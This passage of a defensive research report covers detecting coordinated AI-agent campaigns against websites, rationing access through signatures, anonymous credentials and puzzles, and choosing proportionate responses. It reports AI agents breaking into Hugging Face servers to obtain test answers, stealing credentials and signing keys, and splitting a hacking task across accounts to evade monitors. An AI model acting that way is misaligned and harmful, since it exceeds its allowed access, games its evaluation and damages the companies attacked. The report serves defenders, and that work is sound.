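*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier Facebook system that shows how comparing accounts can also slow a campaign down. The system looks for a group of accounts that all liked the same pages and liked each one within a short period. These periods can fall at different times for different pages, so waiting a month between pages doesn't help the attacker.

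Suppose the system flags any 20 accounts that like the same five pages, each page within one week. An operator with 1,000 accounts can use all of them on four pages without being flagged. From the fifth page on, only 19 of the accounts can like each page in any one week, an average of fewer than three a day. Beutel and colleagues call this "multi-user rate limiting". It is far stricter than any limit Facebook could place on one person, because a person may well like five pages in an afternoon.

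More accounts still help the operator, but each new one adds only about four quick likes. A cleverer arrangement might achieve more, but Beutel and colleagues could not calculate the best one because it depends on a then-unsolved problem in graph theory.

All 22 of the groups checked, which the system caught in February 2013, had produced their likes by deceit. The cause was a malicious browser extension in 13 cases and fake accounts in only five. A check on whether each account belonged to a real person would therefore have missed most of these groups. In a separate test with artificial data, one run found nearly all the members of large groups but had trouble with groups barely big enough to count as suspicious.

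### What agents change

The Facebook systems work because a script makes every account do nearly the same thing. But agents working towards one goal may choose different pages, write different messages and take different amounts of time. They can also divide the job. If forty agents each copy a different part of a shop's catalogue, no two of them open the same product page, so their similarity is zero.

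The result also depends on what the site compares. In the earlier example, where 1,200 sessions each request password resets for ten people, any two sessions have a similarity of zero if the site compares the people they target. If it compares the pages they open, the sessions look identical to each other, but also to those of honest visitors who forgot their passwords.

A site therefore has to look for things that a campaign can't easily vary, such as its target. Agents that want the answers to a particular test may take different routes, but they will eventually open the files that contain them, as they did at Hugging Face. Javed and Paxson used the same idea when they grouped machines by the servers they tried.

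Stolen credentials can also link sessions. If an agent finds a working token and shares it, other agents will use it from their own machines, and the account will appear active in several unlikely places. Elastic, a security software company, includes a rule for this in its list of defences after the Hugging Face break-in. The rule flags a cloud access token used from several addresses. Honest customers can also trigger it, for instance when they connect through a privacy service, so the rule is better for linking sessions than for proving theft.

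Agents that cooperate also need somewhere to leave messages, files and results. The campaigns of 2026 used a package server, an old wiki and public datasets. Operators who host such exchanges can look for accounts that read from and write to the same obscure file, especially if the accounts have no other connection. Operators of sites that the agents only attack may never see the exchanges.

Finally, agents repeat one another's discoveries. The forty agents at the shop in the earlier example all switched to an obscure data feed once one of them had found it. Suppose the shop has 10,000 sessions an hour, and only one in 100,000 normally requests that feed. The shop should expect one such session every ten hours, so forty in one hour would be very strange. There could still be an innocent explanation, such as someone posting the link on a forum. But sharing a rare action is much stronger evidence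 of a campaign than sharing a common one, such as opening the home page, so a similarity measure should give it more weight.

Attackers also tend to use the same software on all their machines, since writing separate software for each would take more work. *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts* proposed using this shared software to link password-guessing attempts from different machines. The method works less well for agents when honest customers use the same popular product. It is more useful when the shared software is rare, or when it appears together with a shared target or credential.

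### Signs of agents in the logs

Investigators can also look for behaviour that is unusual for both people and ordinary scripts. According to Elastic, Hugging Face's responders noticed that the agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes within seconds. Several agents may have been doing the same job in parallel, or one may have lost track of what it had done. The agents often followed skilled steps with malformed or pointless commands, and some of the input was incoherent.

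The agents also took routes that no sensible person would choose, such as breaking into a company's servers to get answers to an exercise. They left encryption keys behind, and their searches contained names connected with the test they were taking. A website can use such names to identify a campaign's goal, which it would otherwise have to guess, and to link sessions that have nothing else in common, since few unrelated visitors would search for the same obscure task.

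Elastic advises using these signs as context for other alerts, not as reasons to block a visitor. That seems right, because a badly written script may also repeat successful requests, and a student may search for the name of a test. The signs also come mainly from one incident. A hostile operator can tell agents to keep task names out of their searches, and better models will probably make fewer mistakes.

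Elastic recommends alerting on outcomes that an intruder needs regardless of its method. An agent can try dozens of ways to steal a credential, but it must eventually read the credential and use it. Examples of such outcomes are a data-processing program opening a command line, a process collecting passwords, and a connection to an unfamiliar address just after a program has encoded some data.

### Joining weak alerts with language models

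Each of these events may look minor on its own, and a large company gets many of them every day. Hugging Face says its alert-sorting system connected them in July, but this may have happened only late in the attack. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a model can connect weak signals than that it can connect them in time.

After the attack, Hugging Face ran language-model agents over its log to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days.

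The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need it.

Elastic sells a similar tool, Attack Discovery, which uses language models to combine alerts from many machines into one account of an attack. Elastic demonstrated it by replaying the Hugging Face break-in with mock data based on public reports, and the tool connected the initial break-in to the later theft of credentials and the spread to other machines. Elastic knew in advance what the tool should find, so the replay does not show how often the tool would miss a real campaign or combine unrelated alerts into a false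 one.

### Searching other sites for the same traces

A campaign that visits many sites may leave only a few traces on each. In Javed and Paxson's data, 16 of the 35 campaigns also appeared at one or more of four other sites with records to compare. On average, about 70% of the attacking machines in those 16 campaigns appeared at more than one site during the same period. A site that shared its list of attackers would have helped the others identify many of their own.

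Addresses are less useful for finding agents that run in a shared cloud, but text can help. After researchers revealed the messages on the German wiki in September 2026, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher, gave the researchers' data to an AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Axios reported in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* that within a few hours the search had found sites not mentioned in the original account.

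A group of volunteers called Swarmchasers continued the search and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most of these sites had only a few posts. Axios warns that many of the finds have not been independently confirmed and that most of the newly found sites had not been linked to any company.

The search worked because the agents wrote in public and reused distinctive language. It can't find agents that only read pages, since those leave traces only in private server logs. To look for them, sites would have to share information about their visitors. Matching phrases also become weaker evidence once they are published, because anyone can copy them.

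### Experiments with misuse spread over many accounts

Detection methods have not been tested on real agent campaigns. The large studies of real attacks predate language-model agents, and the recent studies of AI misuse insert artificial campaigns into ordinary traffic. Most of these recent studies also assume the defender is a model provider that can read its users' prompts, whereas a website has only the requests it receives.

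One approach is to keep a history of each user, so that a harmful task split over several conversations becomes visible. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests a defence of this kind, but acknowledges that an attacker could get around it by switching accounts.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks across accounts, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. To test it, they built an attack in which one model split a hacking exercise into jobs that looked like ordinary programming and gave them to agents with separate accounts. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught this attack a fifth as often as it caught earlier types of attack.

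Their monitor works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a score for how suspicious it looks.
2. The system converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts it in the group with the most similar earlier conversations.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious entries from all accounts. When enough of them build up, or when one request has a high score, the system collects the related conversations.
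4. A language model reads these together and decides whether they are parts of one attack.

Comparing a request with a few group averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation, so about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay. The monitor detected the distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor did. A website could try the same method on summaries of its sessions, but Brown and colleagues did not test this.

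Brown and colleagues simulated traffic with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They found that the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a real service would probably have far more of it. With more users, each group contains more innocent conversations that happen to resemble parts of an attack.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, examined this problem with real chat logs. The artificial campaigns used 50 accounts to collect a model's answers, which an attacker could use to train a copy of the model. Each account sent about as many questions as a typical user. The detector compared each account's topics with those in recent normal traffic, then looked for accounts whose topics differed from normal traffic in the same direction.

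On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the detector caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When the attacker mixed in natural questions to hide the pattern, the best version caught the campaign in 50 to 96% of weeks. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost nothing.

The main difficulty is that honest people also coordinate. Students ask about the same homework, and companies run the same script from several accounts. Khilar found that harmless groups testing a model with a standard set of mathematics questions set off one version of the detector in 79 to 80% of weeks, as often as a real attempt at copying did.

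Khilar also gives an upper limit on how often any detector can catch the campaign. Suppose that in a fraction *π* of weeks there is an honest group whose questions look exactly like the campaign's. A detector that raises false alarms in at most a fraction *α* of weeks can then catch the campaign at most a fraction *α*/*π* of the time. If such a group appears in one week out of five and the company accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it will catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. To do better, the company needs another kind of evidence that separates the campaign from the honest group, like the shared delivery address in the shop example.

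The campaigns in this study were also large compared with the surrounding traffic. The 50 accounts made up 14 to 50% of the accounts in each test. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught them reliably without too many false alarms. An attacker could also increase activity slowly over several weeks so that the detector learns to treat it as normal.

However, campaigns that escaped every detector gave the attacker at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did, because their natural-looking questions were less useful for training a copy.

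When the detector did raise an alarm, nearly all the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. In the earlier tests it flagged only 12 to 31% of the campaign's accounts, but that is enough to start an investigation. In a further test, Khilar assumed the company had already identified 30% of the accounts by other means, such as payment details. A search for similar accounts then found 96 to 100% of the whole campaign, although this test used thresholds tuned on the same data and assumed the company knew how many accounts to look for.

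## Can access be rationed by signed identity, anonymous allowance or computing cost?

Comparing visitors fails when an honest group looks just like a campaign. A site can instead ask every visitor for something that is hard to obtain in bulk, such as a signature from the company that runs the agent, a token from a limited allowance, or the answer to a puzzle that takes computing time.

### Signed requests

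Web Bot Auth identifies a bot by a cryptographic signature instead of a name in a header, which anyone can copy, or an IP address, which the bot may share with others. The bot's operator has a private key, which creates signatures, and a matching public key, which can only check them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the process:

1. The operator publishes its public key in a file on a website it controls, normally at a fixed location.
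2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting, the time of signing and an expiry time. Three extra headers carry the signature, a list of what it covers, and the URL where the site can find the public key.
3. The site fetches the key file and stores a copy for later requests. A company in front of the site, such as Cloudflare, can do this for it.
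4. If the signature is valid, the site knows that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that URL. It can then log, limit or block requests by URL.

The signature doesn't depend on the visitor's IP address. If the 1,200 sessions in the password-reset example all sign as one platform, the site can count their 12,000 requests together, however many addresses they use.

A signature that covers only the site's name is valid for any page there until it expires, so someone who intercepts it can reuse it. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). If an operator's private key is stolen, the operator can only remove the public key from its file, and each site will accept the stolen key until the site's stored copy of that file expires.

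Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a working group that October, and the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026. The draft is meant to become a standard but isn't one yet. The IETF's *WG Action*, which announced the group, lists protection against impersonation and helping sites manage their resources among its purposes.

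Several large companies adopted request signing before the standard was finished. In April 2026, Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* listed OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud division and Cloudflare itself as signing requests from their platforms. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes a test limited to some of the AI agents on its infrastructure. Google signs only some of those agents' requests and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses by default, as Rijo notes. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have also added support.

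### Why a hostile campaign would not sign

Signing is voluntary. Meunier and Major point out that most web requests carry no signature, and that a site can't infer anything about the sender from a missing one. Ordinary browsers don't sign requests, so a site that refused all unsigned requests would lose its human visitors.

An operator can also sign under a new identity at any time. Meunier and Major did not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. An operator with a single domain can publish a different key under each subdomain. A site that gave every new signer a full allowance would repeat the mistake of limiting each address separately. It would do better to limit unknown signers by registered domain, as Let's Encrypt does with certificates, or to make them all share one small allowance.

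A site can safely give a larger allowance to signers it already knows, but someone has to decide which signers qualify. Cloudflare keeps a list of "signed agents". Cloudflare's *The age of agents* says that end users must generally direct a listed agent, its platform must sign the requests, and the agent must follow Cloudflare's policy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that operators have to apply and reach a minimum amount of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. It calls the list both quality control and gatekeeping. Quality control is hard to separate from gatekeeping here because an honest newcomer has no more of a track record than a campaign using a new domain.

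Operators could make some of the judgement easier by stating their intentions. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a file format for publishing an operator's identity, its purpose and the request rate that sites should expect. A site could set its limit near the stated rate. This would help contain a fault on an honest platform, but a dishonest one could state any rate.

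### One platform with many users

The signature identifies the platform, but not the customer who sent the agent. Suppose all 5,000 agents at the shoe sale come from one platform, with 1,000 working for the reseller and 4,000 for separate, honest customers. If the shop accepts 1,000 of the platform's orders at random, about 200 go to the reseller and 800 to honest customers, leaving about 3,200 honest customers without shoes. Blocking the platform would turn away all 4,000 honest customers.

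The platform could sign each customer's requests with a different key, but then every site could track that customer across the web. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) rejects this use of Web Bot Auth as an unacceptable privacy risk. Meunier and Major likewise recommend keys that represent a company or a product, not a person.

A site that requires people to log in can use its own accounts instead. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that in November 2026 Cloudflare promoted a way to act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. It relies on a scrambled account identifier that differs on every site. According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, the feature is in early access for some enterprise customers. It can't help on pages that people visit without logging in, and a reseller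 with 1,000 accounts would have 1,000 identifiers.

Cloudflare also announced a coalition to develop open standards that would let an agent prove whom it works for, but it did not name the members. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco, and asks what identifying them would mean for the people they represent.

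### Tokens that can't be traced

Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, lets a site limit each user without learning who the user is. An attester first checks the user, for instance by asking for a login or a solved CAPTCHA. An issuer then provides a fixed number of tokens, and the user sends one with each request. An AI agent platform could act as the attester and allow each customer, say, 100 tokens an hour.

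The issuer signs each token without seeing it, using a method called a blind signature. In a simplified version based on the RSA cryptosystem, the issuer has a public key (*n*, *e*) and a private exponent *d*. All the arithmetic is modulo *n*:

1. The user's software picks a random serial number *k* and computes its hash *h*. It also picks a random number *r* and sends the issuer *h* × *r*^*e*. Because *r* is random, this product reveals nothing about *h*.
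2. The issuer raises the product to the power *d* and returns the result, which equals *h*^*d* × *r*.
3. The user's software divides by *r*. This leaves *h*^*d*, a valid signature on the serial number.
4. To make a request, the software sends *k* and the signature. The site checks the signature with the public key and looks up *k* in its list of spent tokens.

A copied token has the same serial number, so the site refuses it the second time. The issuer never saw *k*, so it can't work out whose token it was, even if it compares records with the site. An IP address or a cookie may still identify the user.

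Cloudflare has accepted such tokens since 2019, and its network handles billions a day, mostly for services that hide their users' addresses. Tokens are less suitable for limiting agents. Issuing each one adds about half a kilobyte of traffic, so the tokens for 1,000 requests add about 500 kilobytes. If a user used the same token at two sites, those sites could link the visits. Nobody can cancel tokens once a user has them, so an attacker can keep using them until they run out.

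### Credentials for many requests

The IETF's Privacy Pass group is considering two newer designs that replace a stack of tokens with one credential.

An Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) lets its holder make up to *N* requests at each site. It contains a secret that is never sent to the site. For each request, the holder's software picks one of *N* numbered slots and computes a tag from the secret, the site and the slot number. It sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that the tag comes from a valid credential, which doesn't reveal the secret. Tags from different slots look unrelated. A holder who has used all *N* slots has to reuse one for the next request, which produces a tag the site has already received. The site can then refuse the request. The repeated tag shows that the same holder made both requests, but doesn't reveal who the holder is.

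An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) works more like a prepaid card. It holds a balance of credits, and the visitor proves that the balance is high enough for a request without revealing the amount. The site deducts credits for the request and returns a new credential with the remaining balance. It can deduct more for costly or suspicious requests. If a password reset takes 33 credits, a visitor with 100 could request three.

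Cloudflare measured the computing time for both designs and for RSA tokens. The first row of figures is based on the assumption that computing time for RSA tokens grows in proportion to their number.

| | RSA tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer's computing time for 1,000 uses | About 2.7 seconds | 1.3 milliseconds | 0.25 milliseconds |
| Site's computing time for each use | 0.04 milliseconds | 0.74 milliseconds | 1.8 milliseconds |
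| Several requests at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Site can stop a holder early | No | No | Yes, by not returning a new credential |

The third row matters most for a massively parallel campaign. A thousand sessions can share ARC credentials and use them simultaneously. An ACT holder must wait for the site to return a new credential before making another request, so a campaign can never have more requests in progress than it has credentials. However, an ordinary browser also loads dozens of files at once, so a site would probably have to deduct credits per page or session rather than per file.

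Cloudflare suggests combining the designs. A visitor would use an ARC credential once at each site to obtain an ACT for that site. The site could then reduce the ACT's balance quickly if the requests looked suspicious. It would still have to judge each request mostly in isolation, although Cloudflare acknowledges that an attack may become visible only over many requests.

Both designs also require the issuer and the site to share a private key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only on sites that use Cloudflare. Versions that anyone can check are possible but less efficient.

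### Anonymity and blocking

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, draft, April 2026) applies ARC to web bots. A bot's operator registers once with an attester, which might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment. When the bot visits a new site, it proves in zero knowledge that the attester has approved it and receives an ARC credential from the site. The proof includes a code that depends on the site and the current time period. If the bot asks for a second credential in the same period, the code is the same and the site refuses.

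The site learns that an approved bot is visiting, and usually which attester approved it, but not which bot it is or whether the same bot came yesterday. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that sites therefore can't use the system to keep lists of allowed or blocked bots, or to audit how a particular bot behaves. To block one abusive bot, a site can stop trusting its attester, but that shuts out all the attester's other clients, which is the same problem a platform's signature causes.

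Anonymity also interferes with detection methods that group visitors by behaviour. A site can see that a visitor with an ordinary account tried 40 usernames today and 40 different ones yesterday, but with unlinkable credentials it sees 80 separate attempts. Rescorla and Barnes warn that patterns of misuse such as credential stuffing become harder to detect. The site can still compare addresses and fingerprints, but campaigns already vary both.

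The draft is at an early stage and has had little security analysis, but the agenda for the working group's July meeting gave it 40 minutes, as much time as the draft on signatures (IETF, 2026). The April version was due to expire on 10 October.

### The check on new accounts

If each credential allows 100 requests and an operator has *K* accounts with the issuer, the operator can make 100 × *K* requests in each period. The cryptography enforces the limit of 100 per credential, but only the issuer's check on new accounts limits *K*. The campaign's 12,000 password resets would take 120 accounts. If opening an account costs $100, which Rescorla and Barnes give as one possible requirement, the operator pays $12,000. If it requires only an email address, the operator pays almost nothing.

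The site can make the campaign more expensive by allowing fewer requests per account. Few people need more than three password resets in an hour, and with a limit of three the campaign would need 4,000 accounts. But the operator could reuse those accounts in the next period, and each would have a separate allowance at every other participating site. An operator who attacks 50 sites can spread the cost of the accounts over all of them.

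Honest users can also lend or sell allowances they don't need. Rescorla and Barnes note that two clients who visit different sites can exceed their limits by working together. For example, someone who never shops for shoes loses nothing by letting a reseller use their allowance at a shoe shop.

Whether this stops the reseller depends on the profit per pair. Suppose the shop sells one pair per credential, and the platform issues one credential to each paying subscriber. If a subscription costs $20 and the reseller makes $50 on each pair, opening 1,000 accounts costs $20,000 and still leaves a profit of $30,000. To stop this, the platform would have to notice that one payment card or one person was behind the accounts. It can do this more easily than the shop because it knows its customers.

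The platform also has a reason to be lenient, since it earns money from every subscription. Cloudflare expects the platform to be careful to protect its reputation, because an issuer could stop trusting a platform that hands out too many tokens. With the existing Privacy Pass tokens, though, sites have no standard way to report that an issuer's tokens often come from abusive visitors, so a careless issuer might keep its reputation for a long time.

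### Proof of personhood

The strictest check would allow each person only one account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes this. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one credential, which the holder could use to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Each person would have only one pseudonym per site, and it would be different on each site. People could still let agents act for them, but 1,000 agents working for one person would share one person's allowance.

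For the shoe reseller, *K* would then be the number of people willing to take part. An operator can pay people to do so, so the limit is still a price. If people rent out their credentials for $5 each, the 120 for the password resets cost $600. That is much less than the $12,000 in the earlier example, though the operator would have to find 120 willing people. Some people should also be reluctant to sell their only credential because they may need it later.

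The main objections concern who issues credentials and who can't get them. A government can refuse identity papers to a dissident or a refugee. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises instead of relying on identity papers, but in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data in Spain. Adler and colleagues list fair access, free expression and the power of issuers among the problems their proposal has to solve.

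Cloudflare raises similar concerns about anonymous credentials in general. A system that lets people prove they solved a CAPTCHA could later require them to prove they have an approved device or an account with Apple or Google. That would exclude people with old phones or unusual software. Cloudflare proposes judging any new method by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser and still use the web. A method that requires a credential from one of a few issuers could easily fail that test.

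Doing without a trusted issuer also has drawbacks. Cloudflare argues that a system for governing access can have only two of three properties: decentralised, anonymous and accountable. On today's web, a blocked visitor can return under a new identity. Douceur (2002) proved in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a central authority, one participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions such as all participants having about the same resources.

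### Puzzles that take computing time

Proof of work needs no issuer, because visitors gain access by having their own computers solve a puzzle. Anubis, free software that the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, puts such a puzzle in front of a website. The server sends the browser a random string. The browser appends a number to it and computes the SHA-256 hash, which looks like a random series of hexadecimal digits. It tries one number after another until the hash starts with enough zeros. The server checks the answer by computing a single hash, then gives the browser a cookie so that it doesn't have to solve a puzzle on every page.

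A hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so a hash starts with *z* zeros once in 16^*z* attempts on average. The default puzzle in 2025 required four zeros, which takes an average of 65,536 attempts. A program that computes ten million hashes a second can solve a million of these puzzles in 1.8 hours. If the computer costs ten cents an hour to rent, the total is 18 cents.

The site can make the puzzle harder, but this also makes people with slow devices wait longer. The table assumes a phone that computes 100,000 hashes a second in its browser, a hundredth of the attacker's speed.

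| Leading zeros | Average attempts | Average wait on the phone | Attacker's time for a million puzzles | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.7 seconds | 1.8 hours | $0.18 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 10 seconds | 29 hours | $2.90 |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 2.8 minutes | 19 days | $47 |

Solving the puzzle is a matter of luck, so some visitors wait much longer than average. About one in 20 needs more than three times the average number of attempts, which with five zeros takes more than half a minute on the phone. An attacker, however, can finish sooner for the same total cost by renting more computers.

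In the first example, the campaign's 1,000 sessions changed address every five minutes, so they used 12,000 addresses in an hour. Even if each new address required a new four-zero puzzle, one fast computer could solve them all in 79 seconds. For AI agents, running the language model also costs far more than solving the puzzles. If the model costs one cent per page, a million pages cost $10,000, and the puzzles add 18 cents.

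Laurie and Clayton (2004) reached a similar conclusion about email in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*. They calculated how hard a puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be if spammers used hijacked computers for free, and got similar answers. Records from a large internet provider showed that puzzles this hard would also have kept a significant number of honest senders from sending their usual amount of email.

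Yet site operators have reported that Anubis works. In March 2025, Bart Piotrowski, a system administrator for the GNOME software project, said that its code-hosting site had received about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours and only 3% had passed the puzzle. Some of the other 97% may have come from people who gave up or had scripts turned off, but most probably came from crawlers.

The computing time the puzzle requires can't explain this, since a fast computer could have solved all 81,000 in about nine minutes. More likely, the crawlers couldn't run the script at all, or their operators hadn't bothered to adapt them. Anubis stopped simple download programs but none of the 16 agent set-ups in the test, which supports this explanation. The benefit can disappear once operators adapt their crawlers. In August 2025, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that AI crawlers could now solve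 Anubis's puzzles.

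## What should a defender do on suspicion, and what do mistakes cost?

On a large site, most of the visitors a detector flags will be honest. Suppose a site receives 10 million sessions a day, of which 1,000 are hostile, and its detector catches 95% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones. That makes 950 correct flags and 49,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are correct.

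Most flags are wrong because there are 10,000 honest sessions for every hostile one. Catching more of the hostile sessions would barely help, since fewer than 2% of flags would be right even if the detector caught all 1,000. For half of its flags to be right, the detector could flag only about one honest session in 10,500.

For every hostile session it flags, the detector also flags about 53 honest ones. A two-second delay takes less than two minutes in total from those 53 people, but a block turns all of them away. The site should therefore start with steps that do little harm and are easy to undo.

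A mild step can also produce new evidence. Suppose the site shows every flagged visitor a CAPTCHA that 98% of people pass and three quarters of hostile agents fail. Prosopo stopped the same share of agent set-ups in Fayolle's test. About 1,000 honest visitors and 710 hostile sessions would fail, so 42% of those who fail would be hostile. That could justify requiring a login but hardly a permanent block. About 240 hostile sessions would pass and carry on.

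### Why a group justifies a stronger response

Suppose the site sorts the day's sessions into 500,000 groups of 20 by something they share, such as a rarely visited page. If false flags occur independently, an honest group has a 1 in 22 million chance of containing five or more flagged sessions, so the site would see one about every six weeks. A group of 20 hostile sessions would contain about 19 flagged ones. The site could therefore act on groups with at least five flagged sessions and rarely punish an honest group.

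False flags often share a cause. If 20 customers use the same new shopping assistant, the detector may make the same mistake about all of them. The 20 flags then provide little more evidence than one would, so the site needs other kinds of evidence before it acts. If the 20 flagged sessions also use one stolen token to reach the same unusual file, an innocent explanation is much less likely.

### From a short delay to switching a function off

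The table lists the main responses, roughly in order of how much they disrupt an honest visitor.

| Response | Cost to the attacker | Cost to an honest visitor | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the session down | Small if the agent already pauses between requests | A short wait on each page | By itself |
| Show a challenge | Computing time, or failure for some agents | Several seconds, or exclusion if the visitor can't solve it | When the visitor passes |
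| Require a login | An account for each identity | Registration, which makes some people leave | When the site drops the requirement |
| Restrict a costly operation | Loss of the export, purchase or search it came for | A wait for that operation, while the rest of the site works | When staff approve the request or the limit expires |
| Revoke a credential | Loss of every session that depends on it | A new login, or a broken program until its owner installs a new key | When the owner gets a new credential |
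| Block the address or account | A replacement address or account | Loss of the whole site, often without an explanation | When the block expires or someone complains successfully |
| Take the function offline | Loss of that function | The same loss for everyone | When the site restores it |

Delays work best against scripts that send requests quickly. An agent that makes a request every 30 seconds loses only about 6% of its speed to a two-second delay, while a person notices the delay on every page. Delaying the valuable result can be more effective. For example, a site might let an account browse normally but wait an hour before releasing an export of all its customer records, and email the account's owner in the meantime so that they can approve the export or stop it.

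Challenges and logins can drive away a shop's customers. On the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network operators, one participant described closing the page whenever a shop demanded a CAPTCHA just to view its products. Another said shop owners resist requiring a login before payment because they want to offer guest checkout. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a shop could leave its product pages open and challenge only visitors who search hundreds of times or try to buy scarce stock.

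### Revoking a shared credential

If 1,200 sessions depend on one stolen token, revoking it stops all of them at their next request, provided the site checks on every request that the token is still valid. Blocking 100 of their addresses stops at most 100 sessions, and only until those sessions move to new addresses. If the sessions use residential proxies, the blocks may after that affect only the households that own the connections.

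According to noze, a single stolen system credential gave the agents at Hugging Face administrator rights on several computing clusters, because someone had mistakenly given a shared account too much power. Revoking the credential would have closed that route into all the clusters, but it would not have ended the break-in, because the agents had other credentials.

The agents had also obtained a key for signing identity tokens, which let them create valid tokens. Revoking stolen tokens one at a time would not stop them, because they could create more. The defender has to replace the signing key, which also invalidates the tokens of every legitimate program that relies on it. A company that has never practised replacing the key may hesitate for fear of breaking its own service.

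Evron's *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* lists the ability to replace all credentials at once, and to destroy and rebuild whole clusters, among the lessons of the incident. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) also counts mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked. Rob T. Lee, one of its co-authors, writes at SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell the agents' scattered test code from real malware.

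SANS Internet Storm Center recommends credentials that expire within minutes or hours, which limit the damage a thief can do before anyone notices the theft. They don't help if the intruder can keep requesting new ones.

### Decoys

A decoy can give a much more reliable alarm than a bot detector because honest users have almost no reason to touch it. For example, a company might place a fake password on a server and raise an alarm if anyone tries to use it, and a single attempt could justify waking someone up.

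Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes how the company adds hidden links to a page when it suspects unauthorised crawling. The links lead to a maze of pages that a language model wrote in advance. The pages are factual but unrelated to the site, so the crawler wastes time collecting useless text. Cloudflare chose this over blocking because blocking prompts the crawler's operator to change methods.

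The maze also identifies bots, since Cloudflare reasons that no person would go four links deep into it. Cloudflare uses these visits to improve its bot detection. A defender can use the maze even on weak suspicion, because a person who is wrongly suspected gets a page with links they can't see and carries on as usual.

Cloudflare's announcement contains no measurements of how much crawling the maze prevents or how many of the visitors it catches are honest. Cloudflare still offers the maze, according to its documentation page *AI Labyrinth*, updated in August 2026. It acknowledges that bots now look for hidden links. An agent that works from screenshots may never see these links, while an honest assistant that reads the page's code might follow one. A site that makes its own decoys must also hide them from screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people.

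Decoy credentials have more support from people who dealt with the July break-in, though the evidence is still limited. In *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, Cox (2026) quotes OpenAI's advice at the Black Hat security conference that doubt about whether a credential is real "ultimately slows down an attacker". Lee argues that agents can't easily tell real credentials from fake ones. Cox, whose employer Tracebit sells decoys, goes through the break-in stage by stage to show where decoys might have raised an alarm, but nobody knows whether the agents would have used them.

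Tracebit has also tried decoys containing text meant to stop an agent by triggering its AI model's safety filters. Cox does not claim that they would have worked in July. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for that test, and an attacker could also use an unrestricted model.

### Alerts and automatic action

Damage grows while an alert goes unread. If a campaign copies 2,000 pages a minute and an engineer takes half an hour to respond, it gets 60,000 pages. A rule that acts within ten seconds limits the campaign to about 330. Delay can matter even more during an intrusion, because each stolen credential may lead to others.

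Hugging Face introduced faster paging after the break-in, but it helps only if the system rates an alert as serious. Cox quotes the company's admission that its AI-based security system failed to do this and "trigger the on-call team", which delayed the response. If the same alerts arrived today with the same low severity, the new rule would not page anyone.

Paging someone about every flag can't solve this, because the detector in the opening example would send 35 pages a minute, day and night. *How to manage alerts*, the UK Government Digital Service's guidance for government digital services, advises sending alerts only for things that need action, such as an unexplained increase in an account's privileges. For the rest, a site can add up weak signals across a group of sessions and page someone when the total crosses a threshold.

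Some responses have to be automatic, but an attacker can trigger them on purpose. If a site locks an account after five failed logins, anyone who knows a customer's username can lock that customer out. If the site blocks an address after ten suspicious requests, an attacker using a residential proxy can get a whole household blocked. A hostile competitor would gain even more by triggering an automatic shutdown of the checkout page during a sale.

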